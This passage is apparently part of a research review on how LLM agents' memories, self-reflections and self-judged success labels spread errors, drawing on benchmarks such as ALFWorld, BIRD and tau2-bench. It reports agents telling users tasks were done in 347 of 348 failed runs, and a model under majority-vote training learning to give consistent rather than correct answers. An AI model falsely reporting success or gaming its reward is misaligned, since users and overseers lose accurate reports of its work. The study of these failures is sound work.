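| ALFWorld | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| HumanEval | Unit tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The pattern fits their explanation, but the comparison is rough. For HotpotQA, "frozen" means the agent never answered the question correctly in seven attempts, whatever its reflections contained. With only 23 HumanEval problems, the gap between 17% and ALFWorld's 32% could be due to chance. The benchmarks also differ in many ways besides their feedback.

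The lessons in the WebShop reflections were sometimes true but useless. In 121 of 218 frozen reflections (56%), the agent described a symptom, such as having clicked the wrong item, without working out whether the item had the wrong size, colour or price.

As a remedy, Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that searches each failed ALFWorld trajectory for actions to which the simulator replied "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop. The program inserts these actions and the simulator's replies into the instructions for writing the reflection. The model then has to explain the listed failures and may not choose its own interpretation.

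With this method, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, compared with two without memory. The additional task was the one with the mug and the desk lamp. Once the command that had no effect was identified, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded on its fourth attempt.

The extracted failures may not fully explain why the reflections improved. The new instructions also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, which could by itself have increased the share of reflections that did so. Dixit and colleagues also tried having the model, rather than a program, quote the failed step. That agent solved the same two tasks as the agent without memory, so extracting the failures with a program led to just one more solved task.

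The same approach helped less with programming. On the four HumanEval problems with frozen reflections, the program supplied the failed test and the type of error, and all 18 new reflections mentioned the error. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of the problems on its first attempt, and these counted as zero since it wrote no reflections for them. On the other two problems, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The agent solved two of the four problems with the change and two without it, but not the same two.

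### Finding the failed step but not the cause

In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether understanding a failure helps an agent avoid it later. They collected 1,821 recorded episodes from six benchmarks, including text adventures, household tasks and web shopping. Two language models annotated the mistakes in each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the important ones.

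Huang and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B three questions about each episode: whether it contained a failure worth addressing, at which steps the failure occurred, and what had gone wrong. Both models answered the first question correctly for about 94% to 95% of episodes, but answered all three correctly for fewer than 30%. The largest share of the errors came from diagnosing what had gone wrong.

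A second test examined behaviour. The agent first learned from an episode containing a known mistake, such as repeating an action that the game had already rejected. It then took over another episode just before the point where a mistake of the same kind had occurred. Huang and colleagues recorded how often the agent avoided it. For mistakes confined to a single step, the results were:

| What the model identified correctly in the earlier episode | Mistake avoided if correct | Mistake avoided otherwise |
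|---|---|---|
| That there was a failure | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| That there was a failure, and where | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| That there was a failure, where, and what went wrong | 48.5% | 37.3% |

In the first row, the difference between failures the model detected and those it missed was not statistically significant, so detecting a failure did not reliably predict avoiding it. But the published rates imply that the model missed the failure in fewer than 20 cases and noticed it in 3,302, so the test was very unlikely to find a difference. The result for a fully correct diagnosis is much firmer, with 363 such cases and a p-value below 0.0001.

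The second row conceals a larger gap. The model located the failure correctly in 745 cases, and these include the 363 in which it also explained the failure correctly. The avoidance rate for the other 382 cases, where the model had the right step but the wrong explanation, is therefore

(745 × 0.346 − 363 × 0.485) / 382 ≈ 0.21

When the model located the mistake but explained it wrongly, agents avoided it in only about 21% of cases, compared with 39.6% when the model had not located it at all. This supports Huang and colleagues' suggestion that finding the failed step without understanding it can be misleading. A confident but wrong explanation of that step may lead the agent to change the wrong thing.

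The figures do not prove that wrong explanations caused the later mistakes. The mix of benchmarks could account for part of the gap. In the household tasks, for example, models located failures relatively well, but agents rarely avoided repeating them. Models may also diagnose failures correctly mainly in situations that are easier to handle anyway. Huang and colleagues measured understanding with separate questions, and an agent's answers may have differed from the lessons it stored.

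A correct diagnosis can also be too specific. In the text adventures, agents running on Qwen3-32B sometimes had to apply a lesson from one subtask to a different one. When the lesson was recent, agents with memory made less progress than an agent without it, whichever type of memory was tested. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents applied their past experience too rigidly.

### Blaming a good choice for bad luck

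Some failures have no useful explanation because the agent made the right choice and was unlucky. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a model turns such a failure into a harmful lesson. The experiment used 256 invented situations, each with a routine task such as sending invoices and two tools that could do it. In a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The tools cost the same, so the agent had no reason to prefer the less reliable one.

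Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned its outcome. A model read the record of that run and wrote a lesson, following ReasoningBank's published instructions with minor changes. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Other sessions received the same log and result, but with an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. In every situation, the log contained enough results that one more could not change which tool was better.

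In a new session, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs after reading a lesson drawn from a chance failure of the better tool, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The lesson had this effect even though the models could check it against the complete log.

In one example, a backup tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs, while the alternative had succeeded in 196. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.7% to 84.4%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson advising the agent to switch tools immediately if a backup failed and the task still allowed another action. This advice is reasonable within a single run, but when the model read it in a new session, it started the next run with the less reliable tool, explaining that the better one had just failed.

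Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote after a similar failure that one failed run was normal variation and no reason to switch tools. It never chose the worse tool in this part of the experiment. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure, including with two alternative instructions for writing the lesson.

| Model | Lesson with ReasoningBank's instructions | Lesson with a warning about luck | Lesson with neutral instructions | Irrelevant note |
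|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
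| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

After a failure, ReasoningBank's instructions tell the model to work out why the trajectory failed, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. The warning about luck tells the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The neutral instructions are the same for successes and failures, and invite the model to say so if nothing needs to change. Both reduced the average, but neither helped Mistral Large 4 much. Nakayashiki tested them only on failures that carried no information, so they might also discourage a model from learning when a tool really has broken.

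Only some of the switching was clearly irrational. In the half of the situations where failures were described in the log as independent one-off events, the lessons raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 percentage points, and this increase is plainly an error. In the other half, the lessons raised the rate by about 18 points, but a recent failure there could be a sign of a continuing fault, so that increase may not be an error.

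The lesson's effect also depended on news of a failure. When the new session read the same lesson but learned that the better tool had succeeded in the previous run, it chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases. Nakayashiki did not test a memory that only repeated the news of the failure, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

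Nakayashiki also planted notes telling the agent to use the worse tool, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never complied in 1,024 runs and Grok 4.7 complied four times. Yet both chose the worse tool in more than 10% of runs after reading lessons they had written themselves following a chance failure.

Lucky successes had almost no effect on which tool the model chose later. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the model chose it in a new session in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is reassuring only for agents with similarly good records, because the log still showed that the other tool was better, which gave the model reason to doubt the lesson. The scripted agent also gave no reason for picking the worse tool, so the model had no faulty argument to adopt.

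### Successes with an unclear cause

A robot experiment shows how hard it can be to explain a success without a long record of past results. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot using camera images and readings of the robot's own position. After each training episode, the simulator's evaluator reported whether the robot had succeeded, and the model rewrote its notes on the task. They then froze the notes and tested the robot on other scenes.

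In a task that involved putting pens in a holder, the robot succeeded in 7 of 15 training episodes. In four of these successes, the evaluator registered success while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be standing in the holder. The adjustment might have corrected something the cameras did not show, or it might have been irrelevant. Because an episode ends as soon as the evaluator registers success, the last action can always receive the credit, whether or not it mattered.

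The model wrote that a small late intervention could come before a success "without proving its exact mechanism", but it still recommended such adjustments. The robot succeeded in only 5 of 20 test episodes.

Yao and colleagues treat pen placement as a case of a lesson drawn from ambiguous successes, but they did not test the robot with the recommendation removed. The same model succeeded in 3 of 20 episodes without any notes from training, so there is no sign that the notes made it worse overall. The notes were much more useful elsewhere, raising the success rate across all 26 tasks from 46.7% to 81.7%. Pen placement is an exception that shows a weakness in this kind of learning.

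In a nut-tightening task, the model's notes included positions from earlier episodes. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 tests with the notes and 2 of 20 without them. In both the successes and the failures, more than half of the robot's movements went close to a stored position. The stored positions probably helped, but following them does not explain why some attempts succeeded and others failed.

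Comparing attempts can correct a false explanation. While learning to insert a peg into a hole, the model noted that nearly identical arm positions could leave the peg at different angles in the gripper. After comparing several attempts, it concluded that the gap between the robot's fingers was not enough to tell whether the grip was good. For the pens, the robot could have gathered similar evidence by sometimes leaving an apparently upright pen alone and waiting for the evaluator's verdict.

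### Mistakes that become advice

A wrong explanation does the most direct harm when it leads the agent to recommend its own mistake. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the self-confirmation trap. The agent makes an error during an episode, endorses or excuses it when reflecting, and stores that conclusion as guidance for later tasks.

In their example, an agent handling an airline booking tries to pay for a change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid, and the system rejects the payment. The agent attributes the failure to the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. Although it detects the failure, its lesson still recommends the forbidden payment. This lesson is hypothetical, but Zhu and colleagues did record an agent without memory trying to pay for a flight change with a certificate.

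A stored lesson counts as a trap only if the task's rules or the system's feedback show that the agent acted wrongly and the lesson recommends or justifies that action. An accurate record of the failed payment would not count, nor would advice to use a credit card. The definition also excludes mistakes that first appear when a model writes the lesson, though they may be just as harmful.

Zhu and colleagues measured the frequency of these traps on tau2-bench's shop tasks, using only tasks with at least one failed attempt. Three people compared each stored lesson with the evidence behind it, without knowing which method had produced it, and the majority decided. The share of lessons that were traps was:

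| Method of writing lessons | Lessons that were traps |
|---|---|
| The agent reflects on its own single attempt | 22% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt per task | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four attempts per task | 11% |
| The method proposed by Zhu and colleagues | 5% |

The proposed method uses different models to carry out the task and write the lessons, and stores a lesson only if two reviewers approve it. Comparing several attempts also seems to help, because an agent that has seen an alternative succeed has less reason to defend its original choice.

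The researchers selected tasks with failures, so these percentages do not show how common traps are in memory banks generally. They also did not publish the number of lessons for each method, so a method with a lower percentage could still store more traps if it wrote many more lessons. The definition of a trap does not depend on the success label, so the figures include errors from episodes that the agent wrongly considered successful as well as from failures it recognised.

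Zhu and colleagues also tested whether such lessons change what an agent does. They selected new shop tasks for which the memory system retrieved a confirmed trap, and ran the agent 60 times under each of three conditions. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. When they removed the lesson, it made the error in 30% of runs and completed the task in 55%. When they corrected the lesson, it made the error in 20% of runs and completed the task in 65%.

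Because all other retrieved lessons stayed the same, this is better evidence of harm than a comparison between agents with and without memory. But the number of different tasks behind the 60 runs is unknown, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The agent also still made the error fairly often without the lesson, presumably because it was already inclined to, which would explain why correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it.

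## How a wrong success label spreads through later tasks

An agent that retrieves a past episode tends to repeat what it did then. If the episode was a failure labeled a success, the agent may fail the same way again, and its judge may approve the new failure for the same reason as before. The memory bank then holds two episodes that seem to confirm each other. This is a confirmation loop, in which a wrong label or lesson shapes later episodes whose labels then reinforce it. Researchers have measured parts of this loop, but their results differ on how much harm it does overall.

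### Agents copy what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents, mainly on GPT-4o mini, through long series of tasks. One agent writes programs to answer questions about hospital patients' records, another predicts the path a self-driving car should take, and a third identifies types of attack from network traffic data. Each retrieves one to four past episodes as worked examples. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following.

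Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so some of this resemblance would appear even if the agents copied nothing. Changing what goes into the bank gives better evidence of copying. Xiong and colleagues started each agent with 100 to 180 examples and compared four rules for adding its finished episodes to the bank. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| Episodes added to the bank | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
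|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched ground truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every episode gave the worst result for all three agents, and adding only real successes gave the best. The differences for network attacks are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

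To isolate the effect of stored errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved episodes but replaced the path in each one with the correct path. This corrected version did better from the start. When the original agent stored every episode, or every episode a model approved, it fell further behind the corrected version during the run, as expected if there is a confirmation loop. When it stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the original agent overtook the corrected version.

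Faulty examples can also do harm when an agent stores nothing new. When Xiong and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the driving agent's starting examples, its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

The health-records agent shows that a bank can be useful even when most of its episodes are wrong. The agent counted an episode as a success whenever it signaled that it had finished, and it added 1,781 new episodes to the bank this way. It answered about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly, so at most 42% of the new episodes were real successes. Yet its accuracy was almost twice that of the agent that kept only its 100 original examples. A program that gives the wrong answer may still show how to search the right table, which presumably helped. The driving agent had less to gain from its own attempts because it started with 180 examples of correct paths.

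### Correct episodes that mislead

An episode can be correctly labeled a success and still be a bad example for a later task. Suppose an agent redirects an order by editing it before the shop ships it. An agent that follows this example for a parcel already in transit will fail.

Xiong and colleagues found signs of this in the banks that contained only real successes. They deleted a stored episode once the agent had retrieved it for at least five tasks and those tasks had gone badly on average. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, while the success rate on driving rose from 50.9% to 51.8%. Since every episode added to these banks had matched ground truth, most of the benefit must have come from removing correct episodes.

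On health records, the tasks in the deleted episodes were about as similar to the new tasks as those in the retained episodes, but the programs the agent wrote were much less similar to the programs in the deleted episodes. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. Their deletion rule may also have removed some good examples, because an episode that the agent happens to retrieve for hard tasks will have a poor average even if the episode is good.

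### How a high score increases a memory's influence

Asadolahi and colleagues describe a memory's influence as the product of how often the agent retrieves it and how much the agent trusts it once retrieved, and an inflated score can raise both.

Some systems retrieve high-scoring memories more often. In the model that Asadolahi and colleagues use, the probability of retrieving a memory with score Q is proportional to e^(Q/T), where a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. Suppose a bank holds 90 correct memories and 10 wrong ones, all equally relevant, and T is 0.5. If the wrong memories have a score of 0 and the correct ones a score of 1, wrong memories account for

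10 / (10 + 90 · e²) ≈ 1.5%

of retrievals. If a lenient judge gives all of them a score of 1, they account for 10%, almost seven times as much. The increase can never exceed a factor of e^(b/T), where b is the amount by which the judge inflates the score. Here that limit is about 7.4.

Other systems retrieve by similarity alone, so the score does not affect which memories the agent sees. But the agent may see the score next to each memory and give more weight to those marked as successes. If a success label triples a memory's weight, a memory wrongly labeled a success has three times the influence it should. In a system where the score affects both retrieval and weighting, the two factors multiply, and the mislabeled memory in this example would have about 20 times the influence it should.

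One assumption of the model is that agents trust high-scoring memories more. An experiment on BIRD, the collection of database questions, supports it. Asadolahi and colleagues removed the success marks from memories that an automatic check had flagged but left their content unchanged, and accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points.

### A model of the feedback loop

Asadolahi and colleagues also model how a bank changes as the agent keeps adding to it. Let p be the share of trusted memories, meaning those labelled as successes, that are in fact wrong. The agent's error rate rises with p:

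e(p) = e₀ + κp

Here e₀ is the error rate when the agent retrieves no wrong memories that carry a success label, and κ (kappa) measures how strongly such memories increase errors. The judge then labels the new episodes. With leniency ℓ and sensitivity s, the wrong share of the newly trusted memories is

eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Of the episodes the judge labels successful, the share that actually failed is one minus the judge's precision. As the agent stores new episodes, the share of wrongly labelled episodes in its memory bank moves towards this value, and this shift changes the agent's error rate again.

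To estimate these quantities, Asadolahi and colleagues ran an agent modelled on Memento on 1,534 BIRD questions. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes with their labels, then planned and wrote a query. The same model then graded the result without seeing the reference answer. The error rate was 32% when none of the retrieved memories was both trusted and wrong, and 61% when all of them were. A straight line fitted to all the questions gave κ = 0.38 and e₀ = 0.32. The grader's leniency was 0.76, meaning it approved about three quarters of the wrong answers, and its sensitivity was 0.90.

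The table follows the model from a bank with no wrong memories, assuming for simplicity that each round replaces the whole bank.

| Round | Wrong share of the bank | Agent's error rate | Wrong share of new trusted memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| 3 | 39% | 47% | 43% |
| 4 | 43% | 48% | 44% |
| Final state | 45% | 49% | 45% |

The bank settles where the wrong share of new memories equals the wrong share already there. That value of p solves the equation

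κ(ℓ − s)p² + (e₀(ℓ − s) + s − κℓ)p − e₀ℓ = 0

With the BIRD figures, p is about 0.45. Without feedback, κ would be 0 and the wrong share would stay at 28%. The observed share was 42%, close to the model's prediction.

The loop does not make the whole bank wrong. Even if every trusted memory were wrong, the agent's error rate would be 0.32 + 0.38 = 0.70. The agent would still answer 30% of the questions correctly, the grader would approve most of those answers, and only 66% of new memories would be wrong. In this model, the bank becomes entirely wrong only if e₀ + κ is at least 1, so that an agent reading only wrong memories always fails. With the other BIRD values unchanged, κ would have to be at least 0.68.

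The close match between 45% and 42% is weaker evidence of compounding than it seems. The figure of 28% assumes an error rate of 32%, which is the agent's error rate on questions for which it retrieved no trusted wrong memories. Those questions may simply have been easier. An agent with no memory at all, which cannot suffer from feedback, failed on 47.6% of the full set. If the grader were equally lenient with that agent, the wrong share of its approved answers would be

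0.476 × 0.76 / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) ≈ 43%

Asadolahi and colleagues observed almost exactly this in the agent with memory, so a hard benchmark and a lenient grader are enough to explain the state of its memory bank.

κ may also be too high. Similar questions tend to be hard for the same reasons, so an agent that got similar questions wrong before is likely to get the current one wrong too, whether or not it reads its earlier attempts. Asadolahi and colleagues checked that κ stayed positive for simple, moderate and challenging questions separately, but three difficulty levels cannot capture everything that similar questions have in common.

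They also recomputed κ for different numbers of retrieved memories without running the agent again. It was 0.38 for the four memories the agent had read and 0.44 for the nearest eight, four of which the agent had never seen. If reading wrong memories were the only cause of the extra errors, including unread ones should not have made the relationship stronger.

The share of wrong memories in the bank rose during the run and then leveled off, as the model predicts. Running the agent on the same questions with different proportions of wrong memories would give a more reliable estimate of κ.

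### Wrong lessons that return after deletion

A wrong lesson can also return after it is deleted. Suppose a developer deletes the lesson that recommends the address book for redirecting orders. The bank may still hold trajectories in which the agent followed that advice, and a model that reads them may write the same lesson again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

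Wang and colleagues looked for errors passing from one lesson to another by tracing which stored lessons the agent had read during the episodes that later produced new lessons. They flagged a lesson as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons descended from a flagged one were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may repeatedly retrieve the same kinds of lessons for hard tasks, which would produce this pattern even if no error was passed on. Wang and colleagues do not treat the result as proof of a causal effect.

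They also compared agents that stored the lessons they wrote with agents that used each lesson for one task and then discarded it. Both groups kept their trajectories.

| Model and benchmark | Lessons stored | Lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

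Storing lessons lowered the success rate in all four cases, with the largest drop for the weaker model. The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from false lessons, because a lesson written for the current task may also fit it better than one written for an earlier task.

### Why noisy labels sometimes do little harm

Agents that rely on their own judgments can still benefit from memory, even when some of those judgments are wrong. On BIRD, the agent with self-graded memory averaged 54.0% accuracy over two runs, compared with 52.4% for the same agent without memory.

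Ouyang and colleagues found a much larger benefit with ReasoningBank. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the model judge's labels were correct only 72.7% of the time, yet memory raised the agent's success rate from 39.0% to 49.7%. To test the effect of label accuracy, the researchers replaced the judge with a simulated one that made errors at random, and varied its accuracy from 50% to 100%. The agent's success rate was similar at accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect labels.

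The test used only 187 shopping tasks, so a difference of several points could be due to chance. It can rule out a large effect of label noise but not a moderate one. It also doesn't cover judges as poor as the one on BIRD, which accepts 90% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. When the agent is right 54% of the time, only about 60% of that judge's labels are correct. A success label from it raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of just 1.2 (0.90/0.76), compared with 2.3 for a judge with 70% accuracy in Ouyang and colleagues' simulation.

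The simulated judge also made its errors at random, whereas real judges repeat theirs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that, on the web-agent trajectories of AgentRewardBench, judges passed 12.4% of failed episodes on tasks no other agent had solved, but 23% to 26% on tasks at least one other agent had solved. Their errors therefore depend on the task. When errors are random, a judge that passes one failed attempt to redirect an order may well reject the next, and the bank will contain conflicting evidence. A judge that always mistakes a saved address for a redirected order will pass every such attempt, so the evidence in the bank will consistently support the wrong procedure.

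Part of the contrast may also come from what each agent stores. ReasoningBank keeps short pieces of advice, and a failed episode can still yield sound advice, such as how to use a shop's filters. Its agent is also instructed to discuss at each step whether a retrieved item is worth using. The BIRD agent instead sees past answers, each marked as right or wrong, and may copy a faulty query. No experiment has compared the two kinds of memory with the same labels and tasks.

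However, advice is not always safer than raw episodes. When Wang and colleagues compared three models on three benchmarks, banks of lessons did worse than banks of trajectories in seven of the nine model-benchmark combinations. They also ran a small test on 30 AppWorld tasks, in which an agent succeeded on 40% of tasks when given skills with correct rules, 20% when the rules were wrong and 23% when it had no skills. The last two results differ by only one task, so the wrong rules left this agent little worse off than having no skills.

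A detailed judgment can also be more useful than a correct label. The web agent in *Hippo* (2026) uses a judge that separates genuine successes from flukes and writes diagnoses of the attempts. Replacing this judge with WebArena's official success labels lowered the agent's success rate on all five websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points. The replacement removed both the diagnoses and the distinction between genuine successes and flukes, so it is unclear which mattered more.

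### Successes that expire

Some labels are correct when the agent stores them but become misleading when the environment changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar reads the list of invited people from a field called "attendees", and the other reads it from "guests". If the agent uses the wrong field, the calendar accepts the request and creates the event without participants.

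Six models each completed a task successfully on one version, then attempted a similar task on the same version or the other one. A comparison group attempted only the final task. The agents could search the documentation at any time. In some runs it was complete, and in others it didn't say what a number meant, such as whether 1 or 4 was the highest priority.

With incomplete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of runs, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in at least 88% of runs for every kind of change, while those with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%.

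Experienced agents largely stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% searched it before making a change, whether or not their experience was valid. Some repeated their old request even though the tool's current definition, which was part of their input, listed the new field. More experience lowered the success rate after a change, from 46% of runs with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

These failures could easily enter memory as successes, because the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation. A memory bank that relied on such reports would store the outdated request again as a recent success. Xu and colleagues did not run the agents through further tasks to see whether a confirmation loop would follow, but every condition for one is present.

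The form of memory also mattered here. In tasks that required information from the earlier one, outdated experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points compared with valid experience when the earlier task was still in the conversation, but by only 20 to 30 points when the agent had saved the experience as notes or a skill. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, which may explain their smaller drop, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

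Agents also copy good habits. When the researchers wrote the earlier task and included a step that checked the stored result, 84% of agents made the same check after their first change to the final task's data, compared with 30% of agents that had completed the earlier task themselves. After a change of version, the first group succeeded 88% of the time and the second group 46%. A stored episode that includes a check may therefore be a better example than a shorter one that succeeded without a check.

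The services were small, and each changed in only one way, without producing an error message. Real software often rejects an outdated request, which would alert the agent to the change.

### Training on self-judged successes

Developers can also train the model on attempts that the agent judged successful. A developer can delete a bad memory, but training on a wrongly labeled attempt changes the model's weights, which affect every later task and contain no single entry to delete.

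In one common method, the model answers the same question many times, treats the most frequent answer as correct, and is then trained to give that answer more often. Suppose nine of 16 attempts at a maths problem give the answer 12 and five give the correct answer, 15. Training rewards the nine attempts that gave 12, so the next vote is likely to favour 12 even more strongly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

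In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on its own majority votes improved at first, but its accuracy on test problems later collapsed. At about the same time, its reward for matching the majority answer jumped, because it had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority-vote training also made two small general-purpose models worse, while a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable.

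Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training can tolerate many wrong labels. Each training step combines the effects of many problems, 256 in their main experiment, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while correct labels push it in a common direction. When each label is wrong independently with probability ε, the average update is

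(1 − 2ε) × the update with correct labels

With 30% of labels wrong, the model still moves in the right direction, but only 40% as far. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share by a fixed rule based on response length, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the errors of majority votes behaved much like random ones. In the first training step of one model, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Even so, the model trained on true labels ended with better majority answers on new problems. Wilson and colleagues found that votes and true labels push in the same direction at each point they examined, but small differences can add up over a whole run. They expect training on majority votes to fail when a model makes the same mistake across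 many problems.

Retrieval offers much less protection against a wrong label than training does. In training, the other problems can outweigh the wrong label, but an agent using retrieval reads only a few past episodes for each task, so a single wrong label can influence it more than the rest.

Averaging cannot correct a mistake that a judge makes consistently. In the survey of agents for physical systems, Li and colleagues describe a robot trained with a learned model of success as its reward. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of handling the wrong object rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's completion signal also raised the success rate, without significantly increasing that error.

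In another case from the survey, an agent had to build its own detector of successful placements and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The detector then labeled 699 episodes as successes, but 91% of them were failures. A robot trained to imitate those episodes would have learned from about 636 failures and 63 successes.

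## External verifiers compared with self-judgment

A lenient judge does the most damage when it makes the same mistake as the agent every time. A developer can guard against this by taking labels from evidence that the agent's model did not produce. A database query would catch the shopper's misdirected order in a fraction of a second, but someone has to write it, and the shop has to allow access to its database.

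| Source of the label | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own model | Slips that the model recognises on a second look | Its own misconceptions | One model call | Always |
| A different model | Slips and skipped requirements that show in the trajectory | Mistakes it shares with the agent; anything outside the record | One or more model calls | Almost always |
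| Execution and system state | Crashes, rejected requests, the real contents of files and databases | Wrong results that cause no error, unless someone has specified the right ones | Little computation, but access to the system | Immediately, for software and simulators |
| Rule-based checker | Departures from a result specified beforehand | Good results in an unexpected form; requirements its author forgot | Expert time for each task | Benchmarks, practice tasks, routine jobs |
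| Retrieved evidence | False names, dates and other facts | Matters that no document covers; errors in the documents | Searches, and a model to read the results | Mostly factual questions |
| People | Whether the result is what the user wanted | Details they overlook | Slow and expensive | Small samples and important tasks |
| Later outcomes | Real consequences, such as a parcel at the wrong address | Failures that nobody reports; which action was responsible | Waiting, and records that link outcomes to episodes | Days or weeks later, if at all |

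Execution often gives one-sided evidence, because an error message proves that something went wrong but its absence proves little. On the database questions in BIRD, Asadolahi and colleagues tested three warning signs that require neither the reference answer nor another model call:

- the query fails, takes too long or gives different results when it runs twice
- the query returns nothing although the question expects an answer
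- the query filters on a name or other text that is absent from the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from an old episode

Of the 649 episodes with at least one warning sign, 90% were wrong, compared with about 46% of all episodes. But most wrong episodes had no warning signs, and only a little over a quarter had any, assuming each of the three banks behind these figures held all 1,534 questions. For example, a query that adds up the wrong column still runs without errors and returns a number. A developer can therefore withdraw a success label when an episode has a warning sign, but can't grant one just because an episode has none.

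Other agents leave similar signs, such as a program that does not compile, a calculation with mismatched units or a citation that leads nowhere. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), agents used a tool to test whether the web addresses they cited worked. Only 0.6% of the addresses in GPT-5.1's final answers were dead. The figure for the smaller GPT-5-nano was 7.5%, because it called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed. A working address does not show that the page supports the claim.

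### Self-correction without outside feedback

The best-known evidence against unaided self-judgment concerns self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer and revises it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined why earlier experiments had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some researchers had used the true answers to decide when the model should stop revising, as in Reflexion's experiment on HotpotQA. They compared self-correction with and without this help on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

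| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with help from true answers | Revised twice without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

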